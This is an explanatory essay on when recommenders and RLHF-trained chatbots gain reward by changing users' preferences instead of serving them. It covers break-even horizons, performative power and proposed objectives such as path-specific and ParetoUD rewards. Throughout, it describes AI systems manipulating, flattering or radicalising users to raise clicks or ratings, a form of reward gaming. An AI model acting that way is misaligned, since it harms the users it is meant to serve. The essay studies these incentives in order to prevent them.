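# When Influencing People Pays an AI System More Than Serving Them

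## Serving a person and influencing a person

Many AI systems learn from how people react to them. A news recommender, which picks the articles a reader sees, learns from clicks, and a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its answers. Such a system can score higher by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by changing people so that they respond more favorably to what it supplies.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) discuss recommenders in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning readers' tastes in more detail or by making the readership easier to predict. The second may happen without any reader changing. If the site runs inflammatory articles, moderate readers leave, and those who stay are more alike. Individual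 readers may also change. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more accurate the next time, and so presumably grow more interested in similar stories. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the readers in a case like this as a form of cheating. The company wanted good predictions about the readers it had, but it specified only accuracy, which both methods raise.

Serving a person means raising the score by giving them what they already want or would endorse. Influencing a person means raising it by changing their preferences, beliefs, mood or reports. The optimizer is the training process or system that adjusts behaviour to raise the score.

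Serving a person and influencing a person can both leave that person satisfied, so the result does not always show which one happened. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

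### How a system learns from reactions

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. For the recommender, this includes the reader's click history and the time of day, as well as the reader's mood and opinions, which the system cannot observe directly. The *action* is the headline it shows. The *reward* is the number it receives, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

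Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next visit and so on, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. With γ = 0.9, a click ten visits from now is worth about 0.35 of a click today. With γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. With γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and the system is *myopic*: only the next reward matters. Some researchers use a plain cutoff instead, so that rewards count in full for a fixed number of steps and not at all afterwards.

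The formula does not distinguish between rewards from serving the reader and rewards from influencing the reader. The reader's mind is part of the environment, and each click depends on the reader's state at that moment. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender that maximizes clicks over time is therefore evaluated at every step according to the reader's current tastes, including tastes the recommender itself produced.

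Some recommenders use a simpler design, supervised learning, which estimates from past data how likely a reader is to click on each item and shows the items with the highest estimates. But several large platforms have looked at reinforcement learning with longer-term measures of engagement, partly to get rid of clickbait, which attracts clicks but soon annoys readers. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find this ironic because a system that considers engagement over the next month can also use strategies for influencing readers that take a month to work.

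Chatbots learn from people in a more roundabout way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers that a language model has written. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next answer, and the reward is an estimate of what a rater would think of it. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so anything the answer does to their judgment along the way counts in its favour. That might be flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission. (Agreeing with people or flattering them at the cost of accuracy goes by the name of sycophancy.)

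RLHF has shaped general-purpose systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and its critics include Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned at lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that such training rewards a high score and does not teach a system to help people. Christiano described the danger as "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant AI systems that pursue goals and that no person could stop.

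### Four conditions

Whether influencing beats serving depends on the optimizer, on the feedback and on the people.

*Capacity* is how well the optimizer can find a strategy and carry it out. Influencing people is often harder to learn than serving them. A headline's effect on whether the reader clicks during this visit shows up at once, while its effect on the reader's tastes appears gradually over many later visits, mixed with the effects of everything else in the reader's life. An optimizer with little data or a crude model of its users may never detect the second effect.

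*Horizon* is how many future steps of reward the optimizer takes into account. No recommender can get a person addicted in one step, as Carroll and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper, but one that optimizes over many steps might. A recommender with a short horizon can still influence people, because sensational or infuriating headlines affect the reader immediately. The same paper suggests that such one-step incentives explain part of the spread of clickbait and angry content on social media. The evidence is circumstantial. Companies have had to deliberately push such content down the rankings, as one would expect if their systems had learned to favour it, but ordinary supply and demand could have produced just as much of it.

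Feedback can also be distorted by noise and bias. Noise is random error, as when a reader taps a headline by accident or a tired rater picks the worse answer. It averages out with enough data. If readers click on 10 per cent of the headlines they see, the measured click rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points after 100 showings and by 0.3 points after 10,000, so a trick that adds one point is undetectable in the small sample but fairly clear in the large one. Bias is systematic error, and more data does not remove it. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, another million ratings will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly. This may be why language models so often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Bias rewards an optimizer for influencing people, while noise can keep it from discovering how, at least until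 it has more data.

The last condition is *malleability*, how much a given exposure changes a person's preferences, beliefs or behaviour. Trying to change people who hardly respond wastes steps that the system could have used to serve them. If people change easily, the incentive to influence them appears almost by default, because nearly every reward of this kind depends on something a person does. How long the change lasts also matters. A shift in taste that fades by the next morning, however large, cannot make up for a week of worse recommendations.

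### Present, revealed and pursued

A system that would gain by influencing people does not necessarily influence them. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

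A recommender has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers whenever some types of reader are easier to predict than others. A myopic recommender will not normally discover this incentive, because the effect on the audience falls outside the one step that counts. But engineers might train twenty copies side by side and periodically overwrite the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy is still myopic, but the selection among them depends on results over a longer period, so it can favour copies that happen to have driven away hard-to-predict readers. This reveals the incentive, even though nobody has changed the performance measure. The system still may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive which readers away may be too difficult, or some other way of raising accuracy may work better.

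Roughly, malleability and biased feedback determine whether the incentive is present, the horizon largely determines whether it is revealed, and capacity and noise affect whether the learner pursues it. These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. If a small recommender in a laboratory does not influence its users, there may have been nothing to gain from influencing them, or the model may have been too weak to find the gain. We can infer much about a stronger model only in the first case. Krueger and colleagues concede that the two cases are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

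Researchers can study whether an incentive is present without running the system, by drawing a causal influence diagram. Its arrows lead from the system's action to whatever the action affects, and on to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the reader's tastes, the system has an incentive to control those tastes. The method's weakness is that someone has to decide which arrows exist and what counts as a "taste" or a "belief", and those choices are far from obvious for a language model.

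Hiding an incentive to change people is also different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Influence that people want

Influence is often welcome. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. People use therapy chatbots because they want to change. Some writers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, which is a simple rule but would count the maths program as manipulative.

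Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes, including *incentives* and *intent*. Incentives concern whether training rewards the system for changing the person. Intent concerns whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This criterion distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a random action that happens to mislead someone, and does not imply that the system has a mind.

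*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, a person who knows about the influence and goes along with it has been persuaded, and a person who knows but does not assent has been coerced. Manipulation requires some degree of ignorance, but not knowing how a recommender ranks its items cannot be enough, because few people know this and nearly every feed would then count as manipulative. Many definitions still rely on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same concepts to European law, accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases.

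*Harm* raises the hardest problem because it requires a comparison. A change from someone's earlier self isn't enough to show harm, since anyone who learns something from the news has changed. Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system gives different answers depending on whether "without" means a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. People can also disagree about whether an influence is harmful even when its outcome is good. When a country makes organ donation the default on a form, registrations go up a great deal, largely because people leave defaults alone. Many would call that a benefit, but some would still say it bypasses people's judgment.

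No combination of the four is generally accepted. Influence is the broader term, and manipulation is influence that is incentivized, covert or harmful in ways the person would not endorse. An experiment can measure influence by comparing people before and after they use the system, or with and without it. Calling the result manipulation also requires an argument about what those people would have accepted.

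### Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the worry about recommenders to a wide public. In August 2019, he, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg published an opinion piece in Wired, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), which criticized the designers of feeds for assuming that human tastes are fixed and called for something like clinical trials before a company releases an algorithm on billions of people. Russell gave a fuller account that autumn in *Human Compatible* (2019), starting from an algorithm whose goal is to maximize clicks. He argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on, because the algorithm can show predictable users items they are likely to click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm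 learns to push users toward such views. The consequences Russell lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

This argument needs more assumptions than its confident tone suggests. Predictability alone does not earn clicks. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable, which suits a recommender judged on accuracy but is worthless to one that maximizes clicks. So the argument must assume that extreme readers click more reliably on something, and Russell's main support for this is his remark that it is hard to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on. The argument also assumes that a feed can move people towards the extremes, and that the later clicks bring in more than is lost in moving them. Finally, it assumes that the algorithm is of a kind that can discover this strategy. Russell addresses this last assumption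 in an endnote that is much more careful than the main text. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have the effect unless it sits inside a system of A/B tests, where a company tries versions on different users and keeps the winner. Reinforcement learning will have the effect, he writes, if the algorithm represents the user's state, or at least the history of interactions with the user.

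In an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum asking whether there is evidence that recommender systems are changing people's preferences, a reader of Russell's book accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what he described but questioned whether any existing one did. The reader argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like would probably swamp any benefit. The reader also distinguished between changing people's preferences and giving them information, a distinction missing from Russell's passage. Showing someone a new YouTube channel may make their next clicks easier to predict, but it may do so by informing them without changing their preferences.

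Russell has since softened his claim about the consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism, though he still states without qualification that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes a more careful claim, that systems trained over long horizons have an incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". This claim depends on how far ahead the system optimizes, but not on extremists being predictable. Later simulations of "user tampering" use a similar idea.

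## How long an optimizer must plan ahead for influence to pay

An optimizer can gain by changing a person only if the change affects its reward. The causal influence diagrams in the first section show whether such an effect is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a recommender in *Agent Incentives*. In their diagram, posts affect clicks both through the user's opinions and directly, because people also click on posts that don't change their opinions.

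Everitt and colleagues define an incentive using a thought experiment. It starts with the posts the system shows and the clicks they get, then replaces only the user's opinion with the one that some other posts would have produced. If such a swap changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the opinion, meaning that controlling the opinion is a means of getting reward. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path from action to reward runs through the opinion.

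An AI system can gain from influencing people only if such a path exists, and even then it may not. The theorem guarantees only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the diagram has no numbers on it. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, which we would need to know to compare influencing people with serving them. Control can also mean leaving someone alone. If annoyed readers stop clicking, their mood lies on a path to reward, and the recommender gains by not annoying them. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention requires the same kind of path as the incentive, but intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain or lose from control.

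Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the diagram for a news recommender and distinguish two claims about user tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. An algorithm *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. A researcher can check this in a simulation by switching the effect off and training again, but no platform can do that with its real users.

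Myopic systems can also have an incentive to influence people, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that the effect is stronger over longer interactions. One can calculate how long an interaction must be for influence to be worthwhile.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose that serving a person earns s per step. Influencing the person earns c per step for the first k steps, while the system is working on them, and v per step afterwards. Over a horizon of H steps, where H is larger than k, serving earns Hs in total and influencing earns kc + (H − k)v. If v is larger than s, influencing comes out ahead when

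H > k(v − c) / (v − s).

The shortest horizon that satisfies this is the break-even horizon. The right-hand side also equals k + k(s − c)/(v − s). The first term is the k steps the system spends changing the person, during which it gives up k(s − c) in reward. The second term is the number of later steps it needs to recover that loss, at v − s per step.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a user, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first time, Bob hates it and the system scores −100. After that he is a believer, and the system scores +100 each time it shows him more. If it leaves him alone from the start, it scores 0. Here k = 1, c = −100, v = 100 and s = 0, so H must exceed 2. The loss and the gain cancel out over two steps, and influencing Bob is 100 points ahead over three.

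If Bob rated the first exposure more harshly, the system would only need a longer horizon before converting him raised its total reward. To prevent that over 30 steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −2,900. One might reply that someone who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would rate it that low, and lower still the longer the system was going to run. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to protect what he now values, and the two Bobs would keep exaggerating their ratings in response to each other forever. The underlying problem is that the sum treats ratings from two different Bobs as if they were on one scale, which a system that counts clicks does automatically.

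### How little change is enough

The same arithmetic shows how malleable a person must be for influence to be worthwhile at a given horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate users who each receive 30 political recommendations. One of them clicks on posts from their own side with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.1. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes such users more likely to click on posts from their own, an effect taken from research on polarization. For simplicity, suppose that one opposing post produces the full effect, permanently multiplying the 0.4 by some factor m.

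A recommender that only serves this user expects 0.4H clicks. One that opens with the disliked post expects 0.1 + 0.4m(H − 1), which is more when

m − 1 > 0.75 / (H − 1).

With a horizon of two steps, the post would have to make the user 75 per cent more likely to click. At H = 30 an increase of 2.6 per cent is enough, and at H = 300 an increase of 0.25 per cent. The disliked post loses 0.3 of a click whatever the horizon, but a longer horizon leaves more visits in which to make up the loss. An increase of 0.25 per cent raises the click probability from 0.4 to 0.401. Users would not notice such a change in themselves, and a recommender would need about two million recommendations in each of two groups to tell the two probabilities apart with reasonable confidence.

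Discounting gives similar results. If later rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step and there is no cutoff, γ/(1 − γ) replaces H − 1. For influence to pay, the user must become 8.3 per cent more likely to click when γ = 0.9, but only 0.76 per cent when γ = 0.99 and 0.075 per cent when γ = 0.999. Kasirzadeh and Evans use 0.999, but their 30-step limit matters far more than the discount.

### Failure, fading and departure

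These figures assume that the disliked post always has its intended effect on the user, that this effect never fades and that the user never leaves. Relaxing each assumption increases, in a different way, how far ahead the optimizer must plan for influence to be worthwhile.

If the post works on only a fraction q of users and the recommender goes back to serving the rest, the required increase is 1/q times as large. A longer horizon can still make up for this.

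Fading is a more serious obstacle. If a fraction f of the remaining increase disappears between one visit and the next, the increases add up to no more than 1/f times the original one, however many visits follow. When a tenth fades each time, the post's increases total at most ten times the original, so the required increase never falls below 7.5 per cent.

If the disliked post can drive the user away, with probability d, the recommender loses all later clicks from a user who leaves. Planning further ahead makes both this loss and the gain larger, so the smallest increase in click probability that makes the post worth showing levels off at d/(1 − d). The table lists this minimum increase.

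| Assumption | H = 30 | H = 300 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works, never fades, nobody leaves | 2.6% | 0.25% | any increase |
| Works on one user in ten | 26% | 2.5% | any increase |
| A tenth of the effect fades between visits | 7.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One user in a hundred leaves because of it | 3.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Planning for 300 visits instead of 30 increases the gain from influence tenfold if the change is permanent, but barely increases it if a tenth of the change fades between visits. Planning further ahead than the change lasts adds nothing to the gain. Repeating the exposure does not get around this limit, because each new exposure loses at least another 0.3 of a click and must gain that back before its own effect fades. How long real changes last therefore matters as much as their size, and persuasion experiments have measured both. Companies have measured the departures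 in long-running advertising tests.

Ordinary turnover also affects the required increase. If 5 per cent of users drop out after each visit for unrelated reasons, a user will make 19 more visits on average, and the required increase is 3.9 per cent even for a system that plans ahead without limit.

How long an influence lasts limits the useful planning horizon only when maintaining it reduces the system's reward. Bob goes back to his old self as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, so his conversion lasts a single step unless the system renews it. Converting him still benefits the system because the conspiracy theories that keep him converted are also what he now enjoys. The same would be true of a feed that gives someone a taste for outrage and then supplies it.

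### When the scorer changes

Textbook reinforcement learning can't represent the two Bobs, because its standard model, the Markov decision process, scores every action with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace this model with a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, which adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. These states cover whatever affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score −100 with one Bob and +100 with the other. An action can change both the outside world and θ.

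In this model, a click-maximizing recommender optimizes *real-time reward*, the sum of the scores that the person's current θ gives at each step. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently than it would under inaction. This definition is broader than the test on diagrams because it includes side effects. If the best policy for some unrelated purpose happened to change people's tastes, that would count even if the changed tastes brought in no reward.

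Their Theorem 1 generalizes the break-even formula. It applies to a person with two possible reward functions, in a world with finitely many states and actions and no randomness. One action irreversibly switches the person from the first reward function to the second, and the system can reach a situation where that action is available. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose some policy's r̄ after the switch is more than ε above the best r̄ that any policy can get without switching, for some ε > 0. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies switch the person.

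In the proof, the optimizer loses a fixed amount of reward getting to the switch. As the horizon grows, that loss averaged over all steps shrinks toward zero, while the gain after the switch stays above ε per step. Only finitely many policies leave the person alone, so beyond some horizon the switching policy has a higher average reward than all of them.

The theorem does not specify the length of that horizon, which for a small ε could be longer than a human lifetime. Its assumptions also match the first row of the table, where influence always works and never fades. Real people forget, reconsider and react unpredictably, so the theorem does not show that a long enough horizon makes influencing them worthwhile. It also does not show that a system would learn to influence them, since it concerns only the best possible policy.

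### Why a longer horizon can also remove influence

Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system cannot carry out a ten-step plan during training if each run stops after five steps. It also gives influence more time to make up for the reward lost at first, as with Bob. Finally, it can take in later losses that a shorter horizon leaves out.

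Their example of such hidden costs is clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks than an honest one, but the disillusioned reader clicks less afterwards. Here c is larger than s, and v is smaller than s, which reverses the inequality, so influence gets more clicks only if H is less than k(c − v)/(s − v). Suppose a clickbait headline gets 0.5 clicks on average, honest news gets 0.4, and a disillusioned reader gives 0.2 per visit afterwards. The limit is then 1.5 steps. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait, but over two steps clickbait gets 0.7 clicks and honest news gets 0.8.

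Whether the system chooses clickbait also depends on how it plans. A system that plans for a fixed period does best by showing honest news until the last step and then clickbait, because the user's disillusionment comes after the period ends. A system that makes a new two-step plan at every visit never reaches a last step and never chooses clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube has successfully tested the idea that longer horizons reduce clickbait.

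As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can start to earn more than serving and later stop. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which serving earns 1 per step, while influencing loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot bring about the change. With 2 to 5 steps it can, but influencing earns less in total than serving. Influencing earns more with 6 to 15 steps, and less again from 16 onwards. The same researchers also construct a case in which influencing earns more at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they do not expect to meet anything like it in practice.

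It can be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Retraining can make a system favour results over a longer period, as can selection among myopic copies, which the first section described. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, based on predicted watch time for the whole session. Each deployment of such a system produces new data on which choices lead to long sessions. Engineers retrain the predictor on these data, and the next version picks whatever now has the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a slow version of a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. With accurate predictions, it converges on the policy that is best over the entire session, so the system's effective horizon is the longest one in its metric. They add that inaccurate predictions, a changing audience and the filters that platforms apply afterwards may weaken the effect,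 and that nobody has yet studied by how much.

### Whose judgment should count

No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment determines the reward.

Real-time reward scores each action by the person's preferences at that moment, so it can favor influence even when the person would prefer inaction both before and after being changed. Suppose the unchanged person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. The optimizer still gets more reward by keeping the person changed, because the changed person's higher scores give it 20 points per step instead of 5.

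*Final reward* is the person's evaluation of the whole interaction after it ends, which is close to what raters provide in RLHF. Hindsight often improves judgment, but here the system has already changed the person who is judging. Once converted, Bob approves of the conversion, so the system is rewarded for converting him even at a horizon of one step. *Myopic reward* counts only the current step. It does not rule out clickbait or flattery, and it loses the benefits that longer planning could bring the user.

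*Initial reward* scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Everitt and colleagues propose a version for recommenders, in which engineers would train a separate model of the original user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then does not increase the reward, provided the preference model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked. One way to ensure this is to train the preference model on how people respond to each post on its own, without the earlier posts that might have changed their minds.

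The drawback is that people are then stuck with their old preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently but keeps getting a feed that leaves it out. The results are worse for Bob. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers record his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Updating the record periodically may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

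Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it protects. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, and his present self would want it to. Once he is a poet, however, he hates the life. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his poet self values each step at −10.

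*Privileged reward* replaces the initial preferences with the ones the designers consider correct, such as those a person would have if better informed. Someone has to decide which preferences those are. Even a good choice may not prevent a case like Derek's, in which satisfying a preference destroys it.

### Ignoring the change instead of preventing it

*Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing, so the standard can change over time. Carroll and colleagues include *path-specific objectives* in this group. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed these objectives from causal influence diagrams in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

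Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method ignores any effect that an action has on the reward through the delicate part. For a recommender, the designers choose a default policy they trust and simulate how a user's preferences would develop under it. They then score the real recommendations by the clicks they would get from a user with those simulated preferences. If the designers cannot simulate a default policy, they can use a rule for how preferences normally develop or hold preferences fixed at their current values.

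A toy example shows how a path-specific objective differs from a ban on influence. A robot earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for taking a long path, on which the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary optimizer pushes them, but a robot with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the robot uses the short path. A penalty for any impact on people would, as Ward and colleagues point out, give a recommender a reason to stop users from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective would not.

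Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions in the recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent added training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations shift their tastes, and accurate ones shift them faster by showing the same topic more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides, but the posts that interest a user most might happen to radicalize them. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable.

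Another technical obstacle is that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effect the method is supposed to maximize. For example, a good recommendation may bring a user back more often, which leads to more clicks but also to more exposure, which changes the user's preferences. Designers want to count the extra clicks but not the change in preferences, and no experiment on real users can fully separate the two, so they need a simulator or additional assumptions.

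Natural shifts reward also fails in the clickbait example. If the score reflects the judgment of a reader who has never seen clickbait, each misleading headline scores as well as the first, and the best policy is to show only clickbait. Leaving the user's changes out of the score removes the reward for causing them, but it also removes the penalty for disappointing people. Initial reward fails here for the same reason. Derek fares no better under natural shifts reward than before, since without the assistant he would have remained an aspiring poet, and by that standard he should become a poet.

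*Constrained real-time reward* closes this gap by allowing only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Among those policies, it picks the one with the highest real-time reward. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' last proposal, *ParetoUD*, permits influence only if every self the person could become would consider the policy at least as good as inaction. They call this requirement unambiguous desirability (the UD in the name). The system may choose any policy that passes, unless another is better for one self and no worse for the rest. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Her future selves would disagree about which career was better, but all of them think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may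 encourage either. In Bob's case, no form of influence is acceptable to both of his selves, so only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases people should ask whether to build the system at all. The condition also depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a feed because it has to show something. In the clickbait example they treat honest news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

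## How much any system can gain by steering people

The break-even horizon marks when influence becomes worthwhile, but calculating it requires detailed assumptions about how people respond. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) found a limit on the gain that requires far fewer assumptions. The limit depends mainly on the firm's *performative power*, the largest average change the firm can cause in the people it serves by changing its algorithm.

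The main example is a video platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch each channel. The platform can do better by *learning*, which means fitting its predictions more closely to its existing viewers, or by *steering*, which means changing viewers so that they fit its predictions. For instance, it might favour creators whose videos are all alike, so that their audiences become easier to predict.

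### Learning, steering and the 4LP bound

The distinction comes from the theory of *performative prediction*, which deals with predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A platform that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it.

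Let R(A, B) be the average loss of algorithm B on people as they behave when the firm runs algorithm A. The loss is whatever the firm wants to keep low, such as prediction error. A firm that replaces A with B ends up with a loss of

R(B, B) = R(A, B) + [R(B, B) − R(A, B)].

The first term on the right, the learning term, measures how well B suits people as they are now. The firm can estimate it from its records. The bracketed term, the steering term, is the change in B's loss that comes from people responding to B.

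Performative power limits the size of the steering term. Let z(u) be the data that describe person u now, and let z_f(u) be what those data would have been if the firm had deployed algorithm f. Then

P = sup_f (average over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]),

where "sup" means the largest value over all the algorithms the firm could deploy, E is the expected value and dist is some measure of distance. The investigator chooses the data and the distance. To study radicalization, z(u) could be the weekly hours that u spends on radical videos, and P would then be a number of hours.

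Proposition 1 compares two algorithms. Supervised learning on past data produces S, while O has the lowest loss of all once people have responded to it. The proposition states that

R(S, S) ≤ R(O, O) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data change by one unit. The proof is short. No algorithm moves people further than P on average from where they are now, so their behaviour under any two algorithms differs by at most 2P. On the past data, S does at least as well as O, because learning picked it for that. People's response to S can then raise its loss by at most 2LP, and their response to O can lower its loss by at most 2LP. If the past data come from the algorithm now in use, each shift is at most P and the same argument gives 2LP.

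### A ceiling on the gain

Suppose a recommender shows only news, apart from occasional tests. Users click on news with probability 0.4 and on outrage videos with probability 0.3. Giving a share x of the feed's slots to outrage videos raises the probability of a click on them to 0.3 + 0.2x. The loss is minus the number of clicks per slot, so L is 1, and P is 0.2.

Outrage initially gets fewer clicks than news, so supervised learning sets x to 0 and gets 0.4 clicks per slot. The best steering policy sets x to 1 and gets 0.5. It loses 0.1 on users as they were but gains 0.2 by changing them, for a net gain of 0.1. The bound allows a gain of 0.8, although even a feed on which users clicked every time would gain only 0.6 over the news feed. The tighter version of the bound allows 0.4, which is still four times the true gain.

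Now suppose that outrage raises the click probability by only 0.01x. P falls to 0.01 and the bound to 0.04, but the true gain is zero, because an all-outrage feed would get only 0.31 clicks per slot. The firm can still steer people slightly, but it has no reason to, because in this example steering increases clicks only if P is above 0.1.

A small P rules out a large gain from steering, but with a large P the gain could be large or small. The bound also doesn't cover what a system gains by exploiting weaknesses people already have. If a platform finds out who can't resist gambling videos and shows them more, that counts as learning rather than steering in these terms, even if those people would rather it stopped.

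Finding the steering policy is a separate problem, because past data describe people under past algorithms. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a firm would need randomized experiments, A/B tests or an explicit model of how people respond. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) describes retraining on fresh data as the default in many applications, but that may not be enough. In the first version of the example, whichever the recommender starts with, news or outrage, keeps getting more clicks, so retraining never leads it to switch. Both policies are *performatively stable*, meaning that each is the best choice for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model.

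Retraining could still lead YouTube's recommender towards the best policy for a whole session, because its target already included each choice's effects within the session. Retraining can miss effects outside that target. Researchers have since extended the theory to reinforcement learning. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier methods in that setting aimed only for a stable policy. The paper aims for the optimal one, which would include the gains from steering.

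### Rivals and personal rules

Hardt and colleagues study what determines P with a simple market model in which people adapt to an algorithm to get a decision they want. For example, creators might change the length of their videos so that a platform will recommend them. Suppose a recommendation is worth 10 to a creator, each minute of change takes 1 off that value, and a rival platform offers 6. The first platform's recommendation is worth 4 more than the rival's offer, so no creator will move more than four minutes from the length they would have chosen freely. P is therefore at most 8 minutes, the distance from four minutes shorter to four minutes longer. If the rival offers 9, the limit falls to 2 minutes. If it offers 10, that one rival is enough to leave the platform with no power.

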